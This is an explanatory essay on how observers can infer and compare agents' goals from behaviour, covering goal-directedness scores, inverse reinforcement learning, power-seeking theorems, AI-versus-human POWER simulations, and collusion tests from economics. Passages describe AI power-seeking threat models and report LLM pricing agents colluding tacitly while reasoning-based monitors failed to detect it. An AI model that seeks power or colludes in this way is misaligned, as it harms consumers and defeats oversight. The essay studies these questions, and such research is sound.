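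Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, which goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best noisy model predicts its moves with an average log probability of -0.50, compared with -0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. The earlier agent that takes A, B and C in 67, 24 and 9 per cent of cases scores 0.27 for the goal (2, 1, 0), out of a possible 1.10. The agent that takes them in 67, 9 and 24 per cent of cases scores only 0.14 for that goal, because the goal predicts its choice of A but not its preference for C over B.

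If the goal is unknown, the score is the highest one found across a whole class of goals. MacDermott and colleagues tested the scores for known and unknown goals in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. Both scores fell towards zero as they replaced more of the agent's moves with random ones.

Their other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true one did. Two agents that would accept any of the four squares, but start in different places, might therefore appear to want different squares.

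MEG can't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it, since an agent that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance, but this would assume that such agents dislike the outcome and aren't just bad at reaching it.

The score also depends on which variables the goal may refer to. If it may refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the agent can be described as wanting to do whatever it does, as in the degenerate pair. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative. A low score doesn't prove that an agent has no goal either, because the observer may have left out the variable the agent cares about.

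MEG is therefore more useful for checking a particular claim than for testing in general whether an agent has goals. If a goal that two agents supposedly share barely predicts the behaviour of either, a high correlation between their inferred rewards is weak evidence that they share it. Computing the score requires running other policies in the agent's environment, and the published tests so far are small. The worked case addresses whether language models choose consistently enough to be described this way.

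### Learning the biases or assuming them

One response to Armstrong and Mindermann is to learn the planner from data as well. This works if some of the data come from tasks whose goals the observer already knows, because any difference between ideal and actual behaviour on those tasks must come from the planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and found considerable practical difficulties. Other researchers have inferred specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences.

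Armstrong and Mindermann argue that each such method, even if it works, relies on a *normative assumption*, a claim about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. Examples are "the agent is close to noisily rational" and "its errors on known tasks carry over to unknown ones." People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share such assumptions.

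We could also look inside the agent. If Alice were a program, we could read the code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are good or when they are bad. That would tell us whether she loves money or loves Bob, provided that the program's variables mean what their names suggest. For a human brain or a large neural network, working out what the internal variables stand for is an unsolved problem.

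Comparing two agents' goals can require fewer assumptions than recovering either goal. The two noisy agents discussed earlier choose A, B and C in 67, 24 and 9 per cent of cases and in 67, 9 and 24 per cent of cases, respectively. If each may be either a noisy maximiser or a noisy minimiser, their goal correlation is 0.5 or -0.5. Assuming that both maximise or both minimise is enough to fix it at 0.5. Assuming that each agent prefers A to B gives the same result, because knowing one of an agent's preferences determines the direction of its others. If neither assumption is defensible, an analyst can still report both values, each with the decision model that produces it.

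## Allowing for unrelated goals that produce similar actions

The two agents described earlier who saved coins, one to buy bread and the other wine, acted alike until they spent the money. The same intermediate steps help achieve many different terminal goals, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. Before treating similar actions as evidence of shared goals, we therefore need to know how often agents with unrelated goals would have acted alike.

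Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, writing about what advanced AI systems might do, proposed that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to stay alive, protect its goals from being changed, and gather resources and information. Later writers often group these steps together as seeking power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits the proposal mainly to Omohundro and Bostrom.

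### Counting the goals that favour each path

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a version of this for Markov decision processes. Suppose an agent must choose between two branches, each leading to its own set of final states, where the agent will stay. The agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters. We can pair each state in the smaller set with a different state in the larger, so the theorem implies that the larger branch is optimal for most reward functions.

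"Most" refers to a count of the versions of a reward function produced by reassigning its values among the states. For any reward function, at least as many of these versions favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) count the goals that favour each action in an example from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death is worth 10 in two of them and a fruit is worth 10 in the other four, so twice as many goals favour going right, even though none of them includes survival as an aim.

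The result depends on how much the agent values later rewards. An agent that cares only about its next step compares only the first state on each branch. If the rewards for those two states come from the same distribution, each branch is equally likely to be better.

Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency also holds for agents that aren't optimal. It holds for any decision procedure, as long as changing its settings can redirect it from the smaller set to the larger one in enough different ways. This includes a procedure that picks a final state at random, but not one that always takes the same action whatever its settings.

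### What one agreement is worth

Suppose one path leads to a single final state and the other leads to $k$ final states. Each agent's rewards for these states are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and the discount factor is close to 1. Each of the $k+1$ states is equally likely to be an agent's favourite, so the agent takes the larger branch with probability $k/(k+1)$. Two agents with independent goals take the same branch with probability

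$$\left(\frac{k}{k+1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{1}{k+1}\right)^2 = \frac{k^2+1}{(k+1)^2}.$$

Two agents with identical goals always take the same branch, so they agree with probability 1. Dividing this by the probability above gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly one agreement favours identical goals over independent ones.

| Final states on the larger branch ($k$) | Independent agents agree | Likelihood ratio |
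|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 56% | 1.8 |
| 9 | 82% | 1.22 |
| 99 | 98% | 1.02 |

If an observer first considers identical and independent goals equally likely, one agreement should raise their estimated chance of identical goals to 67 per cent if $k$ is 1, but to only 55 per cent if $k$ is 9.

The ratio of 1.22 applies if we learn only that the agents agreed. If we also see which branch they took, their agreement is weaker evidence of shared goals when they took the larger branch and much stronger evidence when they took the smaller one. With $k = 9$, two agents with identical goals both take the larger branch 90 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for two agents with independent goals, a ratio of 1.11. For the smaller branch, the figures are 10 per cent and 1 per cent, a ratio of 10.

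The same difference appears in goal correlations. If each agent's rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, the goal correlation over the ten final states averages 0 across all pairs. The average is 0.004 among pairs who both take the larger branch and 0.31 among pairs who both take the smaller one.

Repeating the same test adds no evidence if the agents are deterministic, because an agent that turned right once will turn right every time. If the agents made the same choice at each of ten different forks with $k = 9$, each leading to new final states with unrelated rewards, the ratio would be about 7.

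Agreement at such a fork isn't even good evidence that the agents have goals. Two agents that pick one of the ten final states at random will also take the same branch 82 per cent of the time.

### Why counting options is not enough

Few environments divide as neatly as this fork. For other environments, Turner and colleagues define a measure called POWER, which is the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do from a given state:

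$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best expected return from state $s$ under the reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for being in $s$, which the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front converts the total to a reward per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. For a very patient agent, a state that offers a choice of two final states has a POWER of 2/3, and one that offers three has a POWER of 3/4.

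In some environments, most agents with unrelated goals will not move towards the state with more POWER. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of goals. This can happen because POWER depends on how much reward an agent could obtain under each goal, whereas the probability of an action depends only on the share of goals for which it is optimal.

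Tarsney defines an agent's power in several ways and shows that power in each sense is a convergent instrumental goal. He also proves that no such goal can rank all the options an agent might face. If two options are unranked, we can't predict which one most agents would take just from knowing that power is useful. He argues that convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

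Agents may also decline an action that would help them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

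Thorstad criticises the argument that AI systems will seize power from humanity, but his distinction also matters for the fork. If scruples of this kind mean that only 60 per cent of agents take the larger branch when $k$ is 9, independent agents agree 52 per cent of the time, and one agreement gives a ratio of 1.92 instead of 1.22. An observer can therefore learn from the theorems that agreement may be weak evidence of shared goals, but needs a model of the agents in question to estimate how often independent agents would agree.

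### Mistaking a shared means for a shared end

Inferring rewards before comparing them doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because an estimator can misclassify useful steps as terminal goals. Van Roy explains in *Reward Learning* (2025) that people's choices often reflect what they expect to happen later. Someone choosing between two cars, for example, considers how well each will age.

He describes an experiment by Christiano and colleagues (2017) with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People compared short clips of play, and an algorithm inferred a reward from their choices, assuming that people judged only what happened within each clip. A policy trained on this reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped there.

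Van Roy says that an inferred reward $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if, apart from its units,

$$\hat r = (1-w)\,r + w\,V^*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V^*$ is the optimal value of each state, and $w$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. When we compare two agents, this error can create a correlation between unrelated goals, because states that are useful for many goals have a high value for both.

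Suppose there are eight states. Agent 1 gets a reward of 1 for having bread, Agent 2 gets 1 for having wine, and neither gets a reward for any other state. The correlation between their rewards is -0.14. Three of the other states, such as having a job or holding coins, are useful to both agents and have a value of 0.9 to each. If an estimator reports values instead of rewards ($w = 1$), the correlation rises to 0.42. If it reports an equal mix of the two ($w = 0.5$), the correlation rises only to -0.09.

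An alternative choice model by Marklund and Van Roy (2024) scores each clip by the rewards within it plus the value of its last state, so it can attribute someone's liking for the ladder to the key.

### Unrelated goals that look opposed

Two agents who want money will behave alike when each is alone, but they may compete when there is only one job. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022; the second name is a forum username) report in *Instrumental convergence* on simulations of two agents in a shared space, where Agent H represents a human and Agent A a powerful AI.

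Agent H first learns the best policy for its reward function while Agent A moves at random. Agent H's policy then stays fixed while Agent A learns the best response to it. This order reflects an assumption that a powerful AI learns so much faster than a human that the human's behaviour seems fixed. The procedure runs for many pairs of reward functions.

The study uses two correlations. The *reward correlation* is the population version of goal correlation described earlier, computed across pairs of reward functions. The *POWER correlation* is computed across states and measures whether the states with high POWER for Agent H also have high POWER for Agent A. Agent H's POWER in a state is

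$$\mathrm{POWER}_H(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_H(s) - R_H(s)\big],$$

where $V_H(s)$ is the return Agent H gets from its frozen policy while Agent A follows the policy it learned in response. The average covers all the sampled pairs of reward functions. Agent A's POWER has the same form.

The smallest experiment used a 3-by-3 grid. The two agents could occupy the same cell, so there were 81 joint states. Each joint state had its own reward for each agent, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

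When the agents always had identical rewards, the POWER correlation was necessarily 1, because they received the same reward at every step. When their rewards were independent, the correlation was about -0.5. Agent H had the most POWER when it was in the centre and Agent A was in a corner. Agent A also had more POWER in the centre, but Agent H's position had almost no effect on Agent A's POWER. The agents couldn't block each other, but the rewards depended on both positions, so each move by one agent changed the value of every cell to the other.

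The experiment produced each reward correlation $q$ between 0 and 1 by giving a pair identical rewards with probability $q$ and independent rewards otherwise. The POWER correlation rose with $q$ and crossed zero at about $q = 0.2$.

That crossing point depends on the mixing scheme, so $q = 0.2$ isn't a general threshold for avoiding competition. At that value, one pair in five has exactly the same goals and the other four have unrelated ones, which is very different from a population in which every pair agrees slightly. Each state's POWER is a weighted average of its POWER in the two pure cases, and another way of mixing could put the crossing elsewhere.

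The follow-up experiment used a maze with 31 cells and independent rewards. In half of the runs, the agents could no longer occupy the same cell, which reduced the number of joint states from 961 to 930.

| Discount factor | POWER correlation, agents can overlap | POWER correlation, agents cannot overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | -0.54 | -0.45 |
| 0.99 | -0.32 | -0.45 |

The rule against overlapping made short-sighted agents less opposed, because being next to each other restricted both agents and lowered their POWER. It made far-sighted agents more opposed. At a discount factor of 0.99, Agent A had the most POWER when it could trap Agent H in a dead end, where Agent H had little. Signs of this appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above 0.9.

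Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as examples, not a systematic study. They tried only uniform rewards, and they note that real rewards are sparser and often much more unequal. Early tests also suggested that the results depend fairly strongly on how Agent A behaves while Agent H is learning.

The study's main limitation for an observer is that it measures instrumental values, not observed actions. POWER averages over many goals the agents might have had, whereas an observer watches one pair acting on the goals they do have. A POWER correlation of -0.5 doesn't measure how often two agents with unrelated goals will clash, and the correlation between their goals can't be inferred from it. It does show that an observer who sees two agents competing for position shouldn't conclude that their terminal goals are opposed.

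### One goal, different actions

Agents that share a goal may act differently because of their positions, roles or abilities. Two people who want to reach the same café will walk in opposite directions if they start on opposite sides of it.

When a shared goal gives two agents different roles, their actions can differ so regularly that acting alike is evidence against that goal. Suppose two agents at the fork with $k = 9$ can see each other and share a goal that requires someone on each branch, so they always split up. Two agents with independent goals of the earlier kind take different branches 18 per cent of the time. In this comparison, a split therefore favours the shared goal by a ratio of 1/0.18, or about 5.6.

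The 3-by-3 grid had a milder case of this. When the two agents had identical rewards, Agent H had slightly more POWER with Agent A in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions swapped (0.914). So two agents with the same goals can have reason to take different positions, with the more capable one where it has more options.

Differences in ability can also mislead an estimator. Suppose two agents both value outcomes A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0. Agent 1 gets A in 90 per cent of attempts, Agent 2 gets it in only 30 per cent, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. Trying for A is then worth an average of 9 to Agent 1 and 3 to Agent 2, so Agent 1 tries for A and Agent 2 chooses B. If both agents choose noisily and the observer assumes that they always succeed, the observer infers rewards of (9, 5, 0) and (3, 5, 0), which have a correlation of 0.65 instead of 1.

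### Comparing the result with simulated pairs

An analyst can correct for this in four steps, by finding out what result the same analysis would give for agents whose goals are independent.

1. Build a model of the environment in which the two agents acted, including their starting positions, abilities and information.
2. Draw a reward function for each agent independently from a stated prior, which is a probability distribution over goals, and compute the agents' actions under the stated decision model.
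3. Record as many actions as the real data contain, and run the same estimator on them.
4. Repeat this for many pairs, and see how often the simulated correlation is at least as high as the observed one.

Because the simulated pairs go through the same estimator, the baseline also includes any similarity that the estimator itself creates.

For example, suppose two agents take the same branch at 18 out of 20 different forks. If each fork has one final state on either side, only about one independent pair in 5,000 would agree that often, so the result is strong evidence against independent goals. If each fork has nine final states on one side and one on the other, 27 per cent of independent pairs would agree that often.

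It helps to simulate pairs with identical goals as well, because differences in position, role or ability may keep their agreement below 100 per cent. For a population of pairs in which a share $q$ have identical goals and the rest have independent ones, the two simulations give an estimate of that share:

$$\hat q = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement with independent goals}}{\text{agreement with identical goals} - \text{agreement with independent goals}}.$$

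At forks with $k = 9$, an agreement rate of 91 per cent would give $(0.91-0.82)/(1-0.82) = 0.5$. So we would expect about nine agreements out of ten even if only half of the pairs had the same goals.

Harris has released POWERplay, an open-source toolchain for estimating the instrumental value of states in an MDP. Such simulations could build on it, but an analyst would have to add the step that infers rewards from actions.

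### How the prior changes the baseline

The baseline depends on the prior, and we cannot work out which prior to use from the agents' behaviour. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney requires a prior that is *symmetric*, meaning that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the probability unchanged, and that does not rule out any range of utilities in advance. Under any symmetric prior without ties, each final state at the fork is equally likely to be the favourite. The figure of $k/(k+1)$ therefore holds whether rewards follow a uniform distribution, a normal one or one with rare, enormous values.

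Sparse rewards create ties, which change how often agents agree. Suppose each of the ten final states is worth 1 to an agent with probability 0.1 and otherwise worth nothing, and the agent tosses a coin when both branches are equally good. Independent agents then agree 63 per cent of the time instead of 82. Agents with identical goals agree only 80 per cent of the time, because their coin tosses may differ, so the likelihood ratio rises only from 1.22 to 1.26.

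Symmetry also depends on how the analyst lists the outcomes. If the larger branch leads to nine tables in one restaurant and the smaller branch to the only table in another, an agent that cares only about the restaurant has two options, and independent agents of this kind agree half the time. Treating the tables as ten unrelated outcomes would put the baseline at 82 per cent and make agreement look much less informative than it is.

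Real goals are rarely symmetric. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count treats all reassignments of a reward as equally likely, although designers try to specify good rewards. Most people dislike hunger and cold, so two strangers' goals will be positively correlated even if neither has influenced the other. Suppose there are 101 outcomes, and the part of the reward common to everyone accounts for 60 per cent of its variance. The goals of two people drawn independently from this population correlate at about 0.6 on average, and roughly one pair in five reaches 0.65. If rewards had no common part, a correlation of 0.65 would practically never occur by chance.

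Which prior to use depends on the claim. A symmetric prior is enough to show that two agents agree more than agents with arbitrary goals would. Showing that they agree more than other agents with the same background requires a prior estimated from those agents. If an observed correlation is well above one baseline but not the other, the analyst should report both comparisons.

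## Separating shared goals from strategic cooperation

When two agents can affect each other, one may help the other without sharing any of its goals. It may expect repayment, fear punishment if it refuses, or want to appear aligned. Suppose Agent 1 can give Agent 2 a benefit $b$ at a cost $c$ to itself. It helps if

$$\phi b + r + f + a > c.$$

Here $\phi$ is the weight Agent 1 puts on Agent 2's payoff for its own sake, $r$ is the repayment Agent 1 expects, $f$ is the punishment it expects to avoid, and $a$ is what it hopes to gain by appearing aligned. Only $\phi$ describes a terminal goal. If $b$ is 10 and $c$ is 3, an agent with $\phi = 0.4$ helps even if it will never meet Agent 2 again. An agent with $\phi = 0$ that expects a repayment of 4 also helps, so the observer sees the same act in both cases.

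An observer who knew $\phi$ could turn it into a goal correlation. Suppose each agent's reward is its own payoff plus $\phi$ times the other's, and the two payoffs are uncorrelated and equally variable over the outcomes we count. Then

$$\rho = \frac{2\phi}{1+\phi^2},$$

which is 1 for $\phi = 1$, 0.8 for $\phi = 0.5$ and 0 for $\phi = 0$. It is -1 for $\phi = -1$, which describes agents that value each other's losses as much as their own gains. If the payoffs themselves conflict, a $\phi$ of 0.5 gives a lower correlation than 0.8.

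### Why more rounds of the same game may not help

Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, uses the ultimatum game as an example. A Proposer offers a Responder a share $s$ of a pot of money. If the Responder accepts, they split the pot as proposed, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. A Responder that cared only about money and expected no further dealings would accept any positive offer, but in experiments people often reject unfair ones.

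Clifton considers two explanations. The Responder may dislike unfair treatment for its own sake. Or it may think that it could meet the Proposer again, or that someone is watching, and want a reputation for refusing bad deals. In his model, offers below 0.4 are unfair, and for those offers the Responder's utilities are

$$u(\text{accept}) = s - F, \qquad u(\text{reject}) = I.$$

$F$ is the strength of the responder's dislike of unfairness, and $I$ is the future gain it expects from rejecting. It accepts an unfair offer of $s$ only if $s > F + I$, so $F$ and $I$ affect its behaviour only through their sum.

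In the fairness model, $F$ is 0.15 and $I$ is 0.05, and in the reputation model these values are swapped. $F + I$ is 0.2 in both models, so the Responder always rejects offers below 0.2 and accepts offers above it. The likelihood ratio between the models is therefore always 1, and an observer who starts out 90 per cent confident in the reputation model will remain 90 per cent confident however many rounds they watch.

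The difference matters when a new Proposer meets the Responder and both know they will never meet again. Rejecting an offer then brings no future gain, so the Responder accepts if $s > F$. The lowest acceptable offer is just above 0.15 under the fairness model and just above 0.05 under the reputation model.

| Proposer's belief in the reputation model | Offers just above 0.05 | Offers just above 0.15 |
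|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.855 | 0.85 |

A Proposer who is 90 per cent confident in the reputation model therefore makes the lower offer. If the fairness model is true, the Responder rejects it and both get nothing. Clifton admits to choosing a prior that produces this result, and any belief below about 89.5 per cent would lead to the higher offer. But a Proposer with a bad prior can't count on data from the earlier games to correct it.

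Clifton adds that strategic settings make the problem worse because there are more models to consider. A Responder that wants a reputation has its own model of how Proposers will react, and an observer has to infer that model too. He suggests choosing priors carefully and building agents that can reason over all the models that fit the data equally well.

### What one equilibrium reveals

Even if the observer can rule out any future dealings, one instance of cooperation reveals very little. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of two hunters who each choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. If the observer sees both choose Stag and assumes an equilibrium, the compatible rewards need to satisfy only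 two inequalities:

$$R_1(\text{Stag},\text{Stag}) \ge R_1(\text{Hare},\text{Stag}), \qquad R_2(\text{Stag},\text{Stag}) \ge R_2(\text{Stag},\text{Hare}).$$

All the other rewards are free. The hunters may have identical rewards, but the following rewards also fit, with Hunter 1's listed first.

| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: Stag | 0, 0 | 1, -1 |
| Hunter 1: Hare | -1, 1 | 0, 0 |

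Each hunter would lose 1 by switching to Hare alone, so both choose Stag even though their goals are exact opposites. The correlation interval is therefore -1 to 1, wider than the interval of -0.5 to 1 for two agents who each picked A from three outcomes. The hunters' choices reveal less because each hunter controls only part of the outcome. Hunter 1 chooses between Stag–Stag and Hare–Stag, and Hunter 2 chooses between Stag–Stag and Stag–Hare, so they never choose between the same two outcomes.

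Freihaut and Ramponi point out that rewards compatible with the observed behaviour can turn the stag hunt into a different kind of game, such as one in which Stag is Hunter 1's best choice whatever Hunter 2 does. They propose studying players whose choices are noisy, for whom the equilibrium is unique in the paper's framework.

### Firms that may share profits

Economists have the best-developed methods for this kind of problem, because competition authorities want to know whether firms with high prices are colluding or just have high costs. Consider two firms that sell the same product, and suppose each one maximises its own profit plus $\phi$ times its rival's. Each chooses how much to produce. If demand has slope $m$, an extra unit lowers the price by $m$ on everything both firms sell. A firm counts this loss in full on its own sales and at weight $\phi$ on its rival's. When both firms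 produce the same amount and total output is $Q$, the price is

$$P = MC + \frac{1+\phi}{2}\, m\, Q,$$

where $MC$ is the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit.

One pair of firms, the Partners, has $\phi = 1$ and a marginal cost of 20. Another pair, the Rivals, has $\phi = 0$ and a marginal cost of $20 + 0.5Q$, because each firm's marginal cost rises by 1 with every unit it makes. When the slope of demand is 1, the Partners add a markup of $Q$ to their marginal cost and the Rivals add $0.5Q$ to theirs, so both pairs charge $20 + Q$.

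If demand is $P = 100 - Q$, either pair sells 40 units at a price of 60. If demand rises to $P = 120 - Q$, either pair sells 50 at 70. Every parallel shift of demand produces another point on the line $P = 20 + Q$, so an observer who doesn't know the costs can't learn which pair is in the market from any number of these shifts. Any $\phi$ from -1 to 1 fits the same line if the marginal cost is $20 + \frac{1-\phi}{2}Q$, and the goal correlation can then be anything from -1 to 1.

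Changing only the slope of demand doesn't help either. If demand is $P = 100 - mQ$, the Partners charge 60 whatever $m$ is. Two firms with $\phi = 0$ and a constant marginal cost of 40 charge the same price and sell the same quantities as the Partners.

### Rotating the demand curve

Timothy Bresnahan's 1982 solution is to find a change that alters both the slope and the intercept of demand. The arrival of a substitute, for example, may make buyers more sensitive to price. Suppose demand rotates about the point where $Q$ is 40 and $P$ is 60, and its slope becomes 2, so that $P = 140 - 2Q$. The Partners set $140 - 2Q = 20 + 2Q$, which gives 30 units at a price of 80. The Rivals set $140 - 2Q = 20 + 1.5Q$, which gives about 34.3 units at a price of about 71.4.

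| Weight on rival's profit ($\phi$) | Marginal cost | Price before | Price after | Goal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 1 |
| 0.5 | $20 + 0.25Q$ | 60 | 76 | 0.8 |
| 0 | $20 + 0.5Q$ | 60 | 71.4 | 0 |
| -1 | $20 + Q$ | 60 | 60 | -1 |

(The last column again assumes that the two firms' own profits are uncorrelated.) The argument works because the rotation does not change the cost curve. To explain a price of 80 with $\phi = 0$, the observer would have to claim that a change in what buyers want also raised the firms' costs.

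Matsumura and Otani (2026), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, establish exactly when this works. Their conduct parameter $\theta$ equals $(1+\phi)/2$ in the example and runs from 0, where price equals marginal cost, to 1, where the firms maximise their joint profit. They prove that the data leave conduct and costs undetermined if and only if demand has the form

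$$P = Q^{\alpha}\, r(X) + s(Q),$$

where $X$ stands for whatever moves demand, apart from the special case $\alpha = -1/\theta$. With $\alpha = 0$, changes in $X$ move only the intercept, as in the parallel shifts. With any other $\alpha$, they change only the slope.

The new theorem corrects a 1982 result by Lawrence Lau, which economists had taken as the general condition. Lau's proof allowed the alternative cost function to depend on demand, which the problem's assumptions rule out. The new theorem assumes that the observer already knows the demand function, that the factors that shift demand do not affect costs, and that no unobserved shocks affect the market.

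Costs are much easier to infer if the analyst assumes the firms' goals. Aryal and Zincenko (2023), in *Empirical Framework for Cournot Oligopoly with Private Information*, treat 20 oil-producing countries as firms that each maximise their own expected profit, and infer their costs from prices and output. This is useful for studying costs, but it cannot test whether the countries share goals, because it assumes that each pursues its own profit.

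### Cooperation under threat

Rotating demand can distinguish cooperation from high costs, but it doesn't explain why the firms cooperate. Suppose two firms both have $\phi = 0$ and a marginal cost of 20, and face the demand $P = 100 - Q$ every period. If each makes 20 units, the price is 60 and each earns 800 per period. A firm that secretly makes 30 units earns 900 once, but if its rival then stops cooperating for good, each firm earns only about 711 per period. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the discount factor is at least 0.53.

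Two patient firms that care only about their own profit can therefore behave exactly like the Partners. The threshold of 0.53 is the same after demand rotates, so they can also raise their price to 80. An observer would estimate both $\phi$ and the goal correlation at 1, although the true values are both 0.

The estimate can also be wrong in the other direction. Kenneth Corts argued in 1999 that conduct estimates are unreliable when firms interact in ways the static model leaves out. Matsumura and Otani explain his point this way: firms in a repeated game may produce the quantity that maximises joint profit and still have an estimated $\theta$ different from 1. The estimate depends on how prices respond to changes in demand, and firms that cooperate because of a threat may respond differently from firms with a fixed concern for each other.

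For example, the change that rotates demand may also make the two firms doubt that their market will last. The threat of a future price war then deters them less, and each firm returns to maximising its profit one period at a time. With the steeper demand curve and a marginal cost of 20, they sell 40 units at a price of 60. Because the price is unchanged, as in the bottom row of the table, the observer would conclude that the firms' goals are directly opposed, although each firm is indifferent to the other's profit.

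Matsumura and Otani note that one can avoid Corts's objection by assuming that the firms are playing a static game. This may be reasonable for measuring market power, but a study of the firms' goals that assumes it rules out repayment and punishment from the start. Matsumura and Otani also trace the conduct parameter to an older model, where it describes a firm's belief about how competitors will react. In some settings this model is equivalent to one with a weight on rivals' profits, so even in the economists' own theory, $\phi$ may represent an expectation instead of a goal.

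### Testing one model of conduct against another

Recent work often compares the fit of two specific models instead of estimating $\phi$. The usual tests estimate demand, then calculate the costs each model implies. If a model is right, the unexplained part of those costs should be unrelated to factors that shouldn't affect them, such as the features of competitors' products.

*An Instrumental Variables Approach to Testing Firm Conduct under a Bertrand-Nash Framework* (Hong, Kim and Kim, 2025) offers a simpler test for firms that set prices for differing products. A firm's price responds differently to the features of its own products than to those of its rivals' products, because the firm keeps the sale when a buyer switches between two of its own products. If firms collude, each firm's price should respond to the features of its partners' products much as it does to those of its own.

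Hong and colleagues therefore run two regressions that predict prices. One groups products by firm, and the other treats the suspected partners as a single firm. A test statistic above 1.65 favours collusion and one below -1.65 favours competition. They checked the method on simulated markets with different values of $\phi$, using 500 datasets for each condition. The method detected collusion about as well as existing tests or better, and it requires neither cost data nor an estimate of demand.

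They then applied it to two South Korean markets. For instant noodles, they found no sign of price collusion, although the country's competition authority had suspected it. For new cars, a model in which brands with the same parent company maximise their joint profit fitted better than models in which brands act separately or collude more widely. The car result is reassuring because the shared goal there has a known source, the common owner.

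These tests are useful even if neither model is exactly right, since the statistic measures only which one predicts better, but they can't favour an explanation nobody included. If two independent firms keep prices high because each fears a price war, their prices may fit the collusive model better, and the test would give the same result as for firms with a common owner.

### Pricing algorithms told to maximise their own profit

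In some studies of pricing algorithms, we know the objective each agent received. According to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), Calvano and colleagues (2020) found substantial tacit collusion, meaning coordination without any agreement, among simple learning programs that set prices. Fish and colleagues (2024) found it among agents based on the language model GPT-4 that were instructed only to maximise profit.

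The 2026 work repeats the experiment with two copies of a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Each copy sets its own firm's price in each of 300 periods, and the researchers ran 20 such games for each set of instructions. A unit costs \$1 to make. Two firms that each choose the most profitable price given the other's would charge \$1.473, and a monopolist would charge \$1.925. The first prices the agents saw were close to the competitive level. Profit gain measures where average profit falls between competition (0) and monopoly (1).

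| Instructions to both agents | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | \$1.669 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit, with explicit encouragement to collude | \$1.782 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | \$1.900 | 0.19 |

We can work out what an observer would infer from these prices with a static model of the same market. If each firm puts weight $\phi$ on the other's profit, its price $p$ satisfies

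$$p - 1 = \frac{0.25}{1-(1+\phi)\,s},$$

where $s$ is its share of potential buyers. At a price of \$1.669, $s$ is about 0.44 and $\phi$ comes out at 0.42. The formula at the start of this section turns that into a goal correlation of about 0.7. Yet the instructions gave each agent an agent-relative goal, its own firm's profit, with no reason to value the other's.

Even a high price is weak evidence of cooperation. The agents told to avoid collusion set an average price that implies a $\phi$ of 0.93, but they captured little of the extra profit that successful collusion would have brought. The researchers attribute this to less rational pricing, and report that prompts against collusion worked better with GPT-5.4. Because the two agents in each game were copies of one model, they may also have set similar prices because they reasoned alike, without either fearing a price war.

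Reading the agents' stated reasoning did not help detect collusion. In another experiment, the researchers altered the model's internal activations, which moved the profit gain from 0.01 to 0.78. A language model that read the agents' reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout. Seven models used as judges also failed to detect the change. The researchers conclude that the written reasoning was never a reliable guide to how the model chose its prices, and they don't think the agents were hiding anything.

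These simulations use a simple market, and the researchers acknowledge the objection that real markets have more firms and less predictable demand. Even so, a simple market is enough to provide a counterexample to the claim that agents who keep prices high together must care about each other's profits.

### Inferring help and hindrance from movement

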